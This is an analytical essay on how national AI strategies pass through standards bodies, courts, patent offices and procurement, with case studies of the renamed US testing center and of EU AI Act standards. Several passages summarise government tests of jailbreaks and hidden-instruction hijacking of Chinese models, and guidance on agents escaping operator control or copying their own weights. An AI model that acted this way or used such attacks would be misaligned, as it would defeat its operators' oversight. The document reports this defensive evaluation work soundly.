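# How National AI Ambitions Propagate Through Standards Bodies, Courts and Patent Offices

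## How a government's AI goals reach less visible institutions

National strategies and statutes set out a government's broad aims for artificial intelligence (AI), such as more investment, protection against harm or an advantage over rival countries. Institutions that few people outside the field deal with then settle much of the detail. Committees of engineers write technical standards, which are documents that set out agreed requirements or methods for a product or process. Patent examiners decide which inventions the law will protect, judges rule on what statutes allow, and purchasing officers choose the AI systems that ministries and armed forces use. A government's AI strategy may therefore affect a company that has never read it, by requiring the company to pass a test before a sale or accept a particular clause in a contract.

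### What the three governments want

On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump's administration released *America's AI Action Plan*, in which it described a race for "global dominance" in AI and promised to speed up innovation, build data centers and power supply, and spread American systems and standards abroad. The plan, archived in AGORA's collection of AI policy documents as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), gives many of the tasks to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards. NIST was to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was to work with developers to test the most advanced models for national security risks,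 such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Federal agencies were to buy large language models, the technology behind chatbots, only from developers who keep them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The State and Commerce departments were to "vigorously advocate" in diplomatic and standards bodies for an approach to AI that favors innovation and American values and counters authoritarian influence.

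China's program comes in two main documents. The first is a domestic order from the State Council, the country's cabinet, titled *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025) and better known as the "AI Plus" plan. Its targets concern use more than invention, with smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. It also tells officials to write AI standards faster in key fields, strengthen intellectual property protection, make full use of government procurement and improve the system under which AI providers undergo security assessments and file with the authorities. The second document, on international policy, is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). It supports the standards work of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, and of two bodies outside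 the UN, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It also proposes a system of AI risk testing, regular safety assessments of AI in public services, and platforms on which countries would recognize each other's safety assessments. Both documents continue an older ambition, which the United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* traces to a 2017 plan for China to become a global AI leader by 2030. In July 2026 Chinese ministries added a plan for international cooperation on data, computing power and open-source AI (Shanghai Municipal Government, *China to step up global cooperation on AI*, 2026) and a separate one on AI ethics (CADE, *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance*).

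The European Union started with a law, the AI Act, adopted in 2024. Its first article sets two goals, to promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI in the single market and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The heaviest duties fall on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, who must run quality and risk management systems even after the product is on the market. Competitiveness then became a higher priority. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, warned the European Commission that Europe was falling behind in advanced technology and that its digital rules burdened companies. The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 offered more computing capacity and simpler rules. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Amazon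 and Microsoft, attributes the repositioning of all three powers to the Draghi report, Trump's return and the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek. European officials now pursue protection and competitiveness partly through the same law, and the two goals conflict whenever someone has to set a deadline or a test.

CERRE finds that every jurisdiction it compares has the same policy objectives but prioritizes them differently. More contentiously, it claims that the 2025 plan moved Washington toward state influence over the whole AI industry, and so closer to the Chinese model. Much of the plan aims to reduce government intervention. The administration ordered a search for federal rules that hinder AI and a review of past consumer protection cases against AI companies. But the claim has some merit, because the same plan gives a great deal of direction over what the government buys, tests,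 funds and exports, and an administration that wants fewer rules for private companies can still use its own agencies to steer them.

### What each institution decides

Standards bodies write documents by committee and consensus. The best known for AI is SC 42, the joint subcommittee of ISO and IEC. Countries take part through their national standards bodies, which have one vote each. An international standard passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Following the standard is voluntary. The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) states that standards can explain how to meet a regulation but cannot extend it. They gain force when a law or contract refers to them. The EU does this formally through "harmonised standards", which European bodies write at the Commission's request.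 Once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a product that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers. A company may comply another way, but it must then show that its method meets those requirements.

A patent office decides whether an invention is new, not obvious, and of a kind the law allows to be patented. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling the invention in that country, normally for 20 years from the application. The office's decision binds the applicant and, after a grant, the applicant's competitors, though either side can challenge it, ultimately in court. An examiner who refuses to patent an AI system on ethical grounds removes a reward for building it but does not forbid anyone to use it, so a refusal is a much weaker measure than a ban.

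Courts can overrule the other three institutions, but only when somebody sues. A judgment binds the parties to the case. In the United States, lower courts must also follow the rulings of the courts above them, and a judge can set aside an agency's rule. Chinese courts do not treat earlier judgments as binding in the same way; the Supreme People's Court steers them through formal interpretations and selected guiding cases.

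A purchasing office decides what the state buys and on what terms. Procurement clauses, the standard terms in those contracts, bind only the companies that sign. But a supplier that breaches one can lose the contract, and a developer that does not want to maintain a special version of its model for one customer may change the product for everybody.

### How a leader can reach them

Orders and appointments are the most direct route. The Action Plan sets nonbinding policy goals, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* (2025). Three executive orders accompanied it, covering the language models that agencies may buy, data centers and AI exports, as described in the law firm Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. These orders have legal force and bind federal agencies as far as the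 statutes permit. In China, the State Council addressed "AI Plus" to every provincial government and every ministry, and put the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, in charge of coordination.

A government can also commission standards and frameworks. Congress directed NIST by statute to write its risk framework, according to the House Science Committee (2026). In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write standards for the high-risk part of the AI Act. Whoever commissions a standard chooses the subject and usually sets a deadline, but the committee controls the wording and the actual pace of the work.

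Participants gain influence in international standards committees by attending. A national body can propose a new ISO project and nominate an expert to lead it, and the person who edits the draft has considerable influence over what the others debate. The International Chamber of Commerce complains that some participants use standards projects to advance their own policy or trade interests. Its member companies prefer standards that come from the market, so it has a stake in that complaint, but the description fits what governments openly announce. In the Action Plan, the White House objected that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Chinese officials can answer that ISO and the ITU are open to all and exist for participation. Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* calls the Trump administration's attitude to international bodies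 dubious and often inconsistent, which is a handicap in a process that rewards years of steady attendance.

A government can use funding to influence parties it cannot command. Besides the purchasing rule, the Action Plan instructs agencies to consider a state's AI regulations when they award AI-related funds, and to limit the funds if those regulations may make the funding less effective. The administration added that it should not interfere with "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation, but did not specify which laws those are. Funding conditions can also spread safety measures. The plan requires institutions that receive federal research money to order synthetic genetic material only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, a precaution against engineered pathogens, and calls for enforcement instead of voluntary promises.

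Lawsuits are the remaining route. A government can sue a state or a company, defend its orders when companies or states sue it, or file its views in a dispute between others. The Action Plan shows how few other tools a president has here. On rules of evidence for AI-made fakes, it had the Justice Department file "formal comments" with the judicial rule-makers, and it gave the patent office no tasks.

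Leaders' control over these institutions varies by country. An American president can direct NIST, the patent office and federal procurement within limits set by Congress, but cannot direct sitting judges or state legislatures. The American National Standards Institute, a private nonprofit, holds the US seat at ISO, so the administration works there partly by persuasion. The European Commission can ask CEN and CENELEC for a standard and refuse to cite a poor one, but it cannot write the standard for them because they are private associations. It also does not control the European Patent Office, which belongs to a separate treaty organization with members outside the EU. Chinese leaders have the most control because the national standards administration and the patent office are government agencies and the courts work under the Communist Party's leadership, although China has only one vote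 in ISO, like every other member.

Even a command leaves room for interpretation. Someone, usually several levels below the president, has to decide what "objective" means in a contract for a language model.

### Why an international standard can bind a foreign market

World trade law gives governments a strong reason to care about ISO committees. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which has 166 members, distinguishes voluntary standards from mandatory technical regulations. An imported product that fails a technical regulation cannot go on sale (WTO, 2017). Under Article 2.4 of the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT Agreement), a government that needs a technical regulation must use relevant international standards "as a basis" for it if they exist or are about to be finished. Under Article 2.5, if the regulation follows the international standard and serves an objective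 named in the agreement, such as national security, human health or safety, or the prevention of deceptive practices, it is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A country that complains has to prove the opposite.

Suppose engineers from South Korea lead the work on an ISO test for AI software that finds tumors in X-ray images, and the test follows the method Korean hospitals already use. Brazil later decides that all such software must pass a test before sale. Article 2.4 of the WTO Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade obliges Brazil to start from the ISO text unless it has a good reason not to. Korean manufacturers already have the test data and paperwork, while a competitor whose home regulator uses a different method has to test its software again.

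The EU lost a case under this rule in 2002. It had reserved the name "sardines" for a single species common in European waters, although an international food standard, Codex Stan 94, let sellers use the name for related fish with a qualifying word. Peru, which exports one of those fish, complained. In the WTO's *European Communities* (2002) ruling, the Appellate Body found that the EU should have based its rule on the Codex standard. Just Food's *WTO confirms illegal nature of EU norms for sardine trade names* records one of the EU's failed defenses, that only a small number of countries had approved the standard. The ruling did give regulators one protection, by requiring the complaining country to prove that the international standard would achieve the regulation's aim.

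The rule has exceptions wide enough to matter for AI. Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement lets a government depart from an international standard that would be an "ineffective or inappropriate" means to its legitimate objective, for example because of fundamental technological problems. Governments could easily make that argument about AI, where test methods age within months. Article 1.4 leaves government purchasing specifications to a different agreement, so the rule does not cover procurement clauses. The TBT Agreement also covers only products. AI inside a car or a scanner clearly counts, but a chatbot that customers reach over the internet may be a service; Locks (2023), in slides on trade policy and AI, lists the WTO's services agreement beside the TBT Agreement among the texts that may apply. Enforcement has weakened too. Since December 2019 the Appellate Body has lacked the judges to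 hear cases because the United States blocked appointments, so a losing government can stall a ruling by appealing it. The EU and China have joined a substitute procedure, but the United States has not. For many countries, the convenience of a finished standard probably matters more than the fear of a lawsuit, since a small ministry can adopt an ISO method much faster than it could invent one.

Article 5.4 of the agreement contains a similar duty for the procedures governments use to check products, and Article 6.1 requires governments to accept foreign test results whenever possible, if they are satisfied that the foreign procedure is equivalent to their own. An international method for safety evaluations, which are structured tests of an AI system's abilities or behavior meant to reveal risks, could therefore spread well beyond the countries that wrote it, even if the method is weak. A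 government that wanted a harder test would have to be ready to justify it. The WTO Secretariat's *Trading with intelligence* (2025) expresses more concern about the opposite danger, a patchwork of national AI rules that small companies in particular cannot afford to follow.

### Two questions for every case

A contract clause in Washington can be compared with a patent refusal in Beijing by asking whether the leader's aim arrived intact, changed, late or not at all, and whether that aim caused the result. An aim arrives intact if the final rule does what the leader asked for. It arrives changed if the people who wrote or reviewed the rule narrowed it, widened it or attached conditions. It arrives late if a deadline passed or the rule came after companies needed it. It can fail because a court blocks it or because nobody with the power to act does so. Some cases fit two of these categories.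 A match between aim and rule is weak evidence of cause. ISO committees often spend several years on a standard, so a text that came out in late 2025 can owe little to a plan from that summer.

The other question is whether the result made safety evaluations and safety norms easier or harder to adopt, at home and abroad. Safety norms are expectations about responsible development, such as testing a model before release, whether or not a law requires it. Parts of the national programs could help adoption, and others could hinder it. If CAISI's tests for biological or cyber risks produce sound methods, other governments can reuse them. Its search for Communist Party talking points in Chinese models may be useful to American buyers, but a foreign regulator could easily see it as a move in a rivalry and trust the center's other results less. China's proposal for mutual recognition of safety assessments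 would save developers duplicate tests, but its value depends on whether outsiders can see how each country tests.

The two answers may differ. A leader who wants fewer rules may get them but also remove a test that foreign regulators had relied on. Another may lose in court, leaving a useful safety practice in place.

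## United States: a safety institute renamed twice

A small center inside NIST that tests AI models shows how far a president's direct order can go. The center has existed since 2023 and has had three names. Its staff published work under each one, so readers can check whether the work changed with the name.

### From "safety" to "standards"

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, shortly after President Biden signed an executive order on the risks of AI. The institute's job was to advance the science of AI safety, with attention to national security, public safety and individual rights. It had no power to regulate. Its announcements, which NIST keeps online, include draft guidelines for developers, a pre-release test of a new model with the British institute, and the first meeting of an international network of such institutes, in San Francisco.

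The institute was based on executive action, so Trump's appointees could remake it without asking Congress. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". By mid-October the office was publishing as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

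The current mandate, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, is almost word for word the one Lutnick gave CAISI in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The 2025 renaming changed the mandate much more.

| | AI Safety Institute (2023) | CAISI (2025), repeated for CAISSI (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advance the science and practice of AI safety | Act as industry's main contact in government for testing and research; help industry write voluntary standards |
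| Risks | National security, public safety, individual rights | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| Foreign models | No separate task | Assess adversaries' systems, including for backdoors and foreign influence, and track international competition |
| Work abroad | Agree on testing methods with other countries' institutes | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments; ensure US dominance of international standards |

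Individual rights disappeared from the list of concerns, and so did the word "safety". The word "demonstrable" also narrows the work, since it seems to exclude dangers that nobody can yet show in a test. But voluntary testing agreements with developers survived, as did the old institute's tests of whether AI models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

The center's outside partners went through the same change. The AI Safety Institute Consortium brought companies, universities and nonprofits into NIST's work on AI testing. In May 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026), NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and shifted its focus to measurement, innovation and adoption, including the promotion of American AI. Existing members had to sign an amendment to stay. The six task groups suggest less of a break with the consortium's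 earlier work. One covers chemical and biological security, another evaluation methods, and a third bias and other limitations of generative AI. A fourth is drafting a preliminary text on testing that NIST can give standards bodies as a starting point.

NIST also applies the new name retroactively. Its *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* credits CAISI with founding the international network in November 2024, seven months before that name was in use. The network has since dropped "safety" from its own name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

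### The "Super Intelligence" order

Trump tried out the new term at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, where he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". About 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence", and the order cites no other consultation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). He signed the order about a week after the speech. The pages he posted also carry the signatures of six technology executives, including Google's Sundar Pichai and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The White House presented an accord with industry the same day. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils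 ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

Agencies have to use the new term in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and the rest of the order applies only as far as the law allows.

The order also kept the existing legal definition, applying the term Super Intelligence to whatever section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code defines as artificial intelligence. That covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that humans set, so an email spam filter qualifies. AI researchers and companies use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect that outperforms the best human minds in nearly every field. A company's legal duties therefore stayed the same, but readers of a federal document can no longer tell from the term alone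 whether it refers to a spam filter or a machine smarter than any person. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until November 28, to draft a definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the one in the statute. On December 6, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still gave the old statutory wording as the definition in force.

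NIST complied at once. It last edited the renamed web page that introduces its AI work, *Super intelligence* (2017), on September 30, the day after the order. The State Department went further than the order required in some respects. In October it sent staff a cable extending the term to emails, speeches and official titles but preserving legal language and historical records, according to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026).

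Other agencies adopted the new term unevenly. Giella found that the State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chain for AI, describes the program as a flagship effort on Super Intelligence but uses "AI" four times further down. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 Office of Science projects on its list have "AI" in their descriptions. Some of this is unavoidable because researchers had already named their projects. Giella judged officials mostly compliant, which is unsurprising after Trump called people who keep saying "artificial intelligence" the enemy.

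Trump's order binds only the executive branch. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep the old term whatever term the federal government uses. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for models at or near real superintelligence.

The change makes NIST's documents harder to trace, because other organizations cite them by title and number. In November the agency issued a draft update of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning systems, which sorts attacks by criteria such as the attacker's goals and knowledge. NIST (2026) announced the update as an "SI Report" numbered SP 2400-102, although earlier editions had numbers beginning with "AI 100-2". The content continues the earlier work, but a foreign regulator that cited the old edition now has to work out that the two documents are related.

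### Standards for AI agents

The largest standards project the center started as CAISI concerns agents, AI systems that act on their own, such as by sending emails, buying goods or writing and running code. NIST launched it on February 17, 2026, with *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. NIST worried that businesses would be slow to adopt agents if those from different companies could not work with each other or with ordinary software, and if customers did not trust them.

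NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes a program that supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols and security research. NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines, which companies can take into standards committees. The National Science Foundation funds work on open-source software, including the protocols agents use to communicate. NIST also studies how an agent can prove its identity. A bank, for example, needs to know which customer an agent acts for and what that customer has allowed it to do.

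CAISI asked for comments on agent security by March 9, and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory asked for comments on identity and authorization by April 2. Industry-specific sessions were to follow. The announcement included a promise to cement "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", a phrase the AI Safety Institute would not have used. The technical agenda is less clearly political. Operators must be able to identify an agent and limit its permissions in order to control it, so the research that makes agents easier to sell also makes them somewhat safer.

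### Tests of Chinese models

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models follow most directly from the president's wishes, since the 2025 Action Plan called for them. Many Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so CAISI can test these models without the developers' permission.

CAISI's tests of Chinese models started with DeepSeek in September 2025. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of its report, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI and Anthropic models on 19 measures, and the American models did better on most. CAISI also reported security weaknesses and censorship in DeepSeek's answers. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and, the same year, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 from the Beijing company Z.ai. In July, CAISI and the British institute examined Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*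 (2026).

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains the method. CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own cloud servers with Z.ai's recommended settings. To check the setup, it first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. It then ran the model, along with American models and DeepSeek's, through nine capability tests, most of them public. The figures below are the percentages CAISI measured on six of the nine tests.

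| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine | 21.4 | not available | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive: hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting software in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
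| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025: advanced high school mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The models score nearly the same on science questions and school mathematics because those tests have become too easy to separate them. They differ more in software and hacking. CAISI combined the results using item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. Each 400-point increase on its scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a model 400 points above one that solves half of a set of tasks would solve about 91% of them. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored about the same as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which puts it roughly six months behind. Its hacking ability matched that of Claude Opus 4.6,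 released in February.

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but it scored well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI wrote PortBench itself and keeps it private so that developers cannot train models on the answers, which also makes the test harder for Z.ai to contest. Still, GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 points on SWE-Bench Verified and 17 on ExploitBench, both of which are public.

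The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's refusals. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working exploit step by step. It answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI also tried to hijack it by hiding instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of the 31 public attacks worked. Against attacks that CAISI's software developed specially for it, GLM-5.2 held up better than other open-weight models but not as well as the American models.

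CAISI tested the models' safeguards under different conditions, and Z.ai could fairly object to that part of the comparison. CAISI ran the American models as offered to the public, with the companies' filters on, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may apply to its online service. It acknowledges that tests of that service might give different results. However, anyone who wants to misuse an open-weight model can also run it without those filters, and can remove its refusals, which CAISI did not try.

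CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, a month after the model's release, and rated it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Twelve days later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), a post from Anthropic, quoted that finding. It added that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's own simulated tests, but never got past those of its Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, so the post also uses a federal test result as sales material.

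### Guidance on incidents and on uplift

Under its third name, the center has taken on a subject close to the AI Safety Institute's original concerns. In October, NIST published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects government networks. The document sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision.

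The central term is "SI control incident", which means that an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. An event does not count if an attacker tricks the agent with hidden instructions, since somebody did instruct it. The three agencies distinguish control incidents from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the harm, which can lie outside computing, for example when an agent moves money or operates machinery without permission. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident.

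Much of the advice is careful engineering. Developers should give an agent only the access its task needs, route its network traffic through a monitored gateway, discard its infrastructure after one use, and be able to stop it quickly. Other advice is specific to the risk of AI systems escaping their operators' control. Developers should watch for channels through which an agent could copy its own model's parameters, and should expect agents to find and exploit security weaknesses often. The last three practices cover contact with affected parties, notice to the government and public reporting. Companies are not required to follow the advice, but the government published it, which makes it hard to believe that the center gave up safety when it dropped the word from its name.

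The Action Plan had also asked for the incident work. In May 2026 NIST gathered more than 400 people from government, industry and universities for a workshop on the subject. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report in November. NIST plans to update its general guide to cybersecurity incidents and to clarify who is responsible when a developer, a business customer and a user are all involved.

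On November 24, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), CAISSI asked for comments by February 22, 2027 on NIST SP 2400-801, a draft on measuring uplift, the difference that access to AI makes to what people can do. Uplift needs its own methods because most AI testing leaves people out. In January CAISI had issued a draft on automated benchmarks, described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which software gives a model tasks and scores its answers. A high score can show that a model answers virology questions well, but not that a beginner using it could do more in a laboratory than a beginner with a search engine.

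The standard way to measure uplift is a randomized controlled trial. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to attempt the same task with or without the AI system, and the uplift is the difference between the two groups' results. If 30 of 100 people succeed with the system and 20 of 100 succeed without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points, or a success rate one and a half times as high. The standard error of that difference is about 6 points, so chance could still explain it. A trial that finds no significant uplift may have been too small to detect it.

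Other choices affect a trial's result as much as the sample size. Experts may gain less than beginners, or gain in different ways. The comparison group may secretly use AI. For biological weapons, researchers have to substitute a harmless task and hope that it is similar enough. A trial can take months, by which time the developer may have released a better model. Two governments that used different volunteers and comparison groups could not sensibly compare their results, so agreed practices would help.

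The same method can also measure benefits, such as how much faster accountants work with a chatbot. In March CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology, and NIST (2026) listed workforce and productivity uplift among the things the work should help measure. The draft therefore suits both an administration that wants evidence of economic gains and researchers who want to know whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen. Its value for safety will depend on which studies people run.

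### Testing before release under Executive Order 14409

The center's evaluations are mostly unclassified, and many take place after a model is public. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks AI companies to voluntarily show the government powerful new models before release. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Mingyan Liu, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes the procedure. A small group of national security officials develops a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model that reaches the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for access for up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which get early access so they can repair their defenses.

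The director of the NSA has the decisive role in setting the standard and determining whether a model meets it. The Federation objects that no outsider could catch an error. It proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centers already hold security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on money from the companies whose models they assess. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because a company turned away currently cannot tell why.

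Secrecy about the test is justified in part because a public threshold would show rival states what the NSA considers dangerous and let a developer tune a model to score just below the line. These reasons apply much less to the choice of partners, because published selection criteria would reveal little and would make favoritism easier to spot. An extra assessor would also use up some of the 30-day window, but the Federation, which admits this, considers the delay manageable.

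The government has been slow to make any of this public. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, a White House official confirmed on August 3 that the voluntary framework was complete and that industry partners would discuss it the next day, but gave no details. On October 9 the Federation of American Scientists still described a classified threshold and a partner status without public criteria, and there is no sign that the administration has released the framework since. Trump's aim of seeing models early may well have been put into practice unchanged, but outsiders cannot tell because they do not know which companies take part or whether the tests have ever delayed a release.

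### How far politics reached the measurements

Critics of the renaming have considerable evidence. A president chose the center's current vocabulary after a social media poll. The center's mandate commits it to American "dominance" in standards and to resisting foreign regulation, goals that suit a trade ministry more than a laboratory. Since June 2025, every assessment of a named model in NIST's announcements has covered a Chinese model, whereas the AI Safety Institute published joint tests of American models in 2024. The report on GLM-5.2 also includes Z.ai's revenue and market value, which have no bearing on whether the model is safe.

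The measurements show much less sign of interference. CAISI described its methods, used mostly public tests and reported results that favored a Chinese company, including its finding that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models. The Action Plan had asked for tests for Communist Party talking points. CAISI examined censorship in its 2025 report on DeepSeek, but its GLM-5.2 report, which covers capabilities, security and safeguards, has no section on censorship. Some of the work also began before the renaming. The AI Safety Institute was already publishing research on agent hijacking in January 2025. NIST has since added to its testing work, and *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) described in July 2026 a service that grades models with exclusive test data.

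The evidence fits the narrower criticism that politics has shaped which models the center reports on and how it describes its purpose, but not how it scores the models. Practical reasons explain part of the choice of models. CAISI can download a Chinese open-weight model but needs an agreement to test an American closed one, and a company that agrees to a voluntary test may not want the results made public. Whatever the reason, readers can see the weaknesses of Chinese models in detail but have to take American models largely on trust.

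The result is mostly favorable for domestic safety evaluations. Developers have new guidance on losing control of agents and a draft method for assessing uplift, and they still have a government partner for testing. But all of this depends on the goodwill of the companies and of the current Commerce secretary, Lutnick. He remade the center without a vote, and a successor could stop the testing the same way.

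The British institute's work on Kimi K3 shows that at least one close ally still trusts CAISI's methods. Governments that Washington is trying to keep from regulating AI may be warier, even if the tests are sound. The new vocabulary is a smaller obstacle. SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee, writes standards for "artificial intelligence", so an American delegate will have to change "SI" back to "AI" before bringing a CAISSI draft there.

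## European Union: a law waiting for its technical standards

The European Commission asked for technical standards to support the AI Act in May 2023, and the first of them, on quality management, was not finished until July 2026. CEN and CENELEC, which write the standards, are outside the government's chain of command, unlike NIST. NIST put President Trump's new vocabulary on its website within a day of his order. While CEN and CENELEC worked, the EU postponed the legal duties that the standards are supposed to explain.

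### From a legal duty to something an inspector can check

Since 1985 EU product laws have set general requirements and left the technical detail to European standards. Legislators developed this method for goods such as toys and machines, and the AI Act extends it to software that can affect people's fundamental rights.

The Act treats software that ranks job applicants as high-risk, and Article 17 requires a company that sells it to run a documented quality management system. The article lists thirteen things the system must cover, including data management, the reporting of serious incidents, and testing before, during and after development. It does not specify how often the company should test, who has to approve the results or which records would satisfy an inspector.

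The Commission started to fill that gap with M/593, a standardisation request, which is a formal order to the standards bodies. It issued the request while the Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the Act. The request covers ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management, according to *European standardization in flux*, a 2026 study by Hennessy and Mügge, two political scientists in Amsterdam. CEN and CENELEC accepted the job, as the Commission noted in 2025 when it amended the request to fit the final law, under the number M/613.

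JTC 21, the joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, writes the standards. It has more than 1,000 experts, more than any other CEN and CENELEC committee. One of its five working groups drafted the quality management standard. Seven Commission officials are observers. They explain the law and point out where a draft departs from it, but they do not write or vote on drafts.

A finished draft goes to public enquiry, in which national standards organizations collect comments from anyone in their country. The enquiry on quality management, the first for any of the requested standards, closed on January 22, 2026, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The national organizations then approved the draft in a formal vote. CEN and CENELEC adopted it as EN 18286:2026 on July 12, according to Digital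 Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026).

Adoption alone gives a standard no force under the Act. The Commission still has to check it against the law and the request. It often hires consultants for this, but for AI it relies on its own AI Office and its research service. The assessors' checklist requires that clauses leave no room for arbitrary choices and that tests be reproducible. An annex to the standard, Annex Z, must match each clause to the part of the law it supports. Another item is that requirements should concern the design and properties of a product, not the competence or resources of a company. A quality management standard consists largely of requirements for a company, so the assessors will presumably have to interpret this item generously.

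If the assessment is favorable, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of conformity then applies, so an authority that finds that the recruitment company follows EN 18286 must presume that it meets Article 17, as far as the standard covers that article. The Parliament or a member state can still object to the standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

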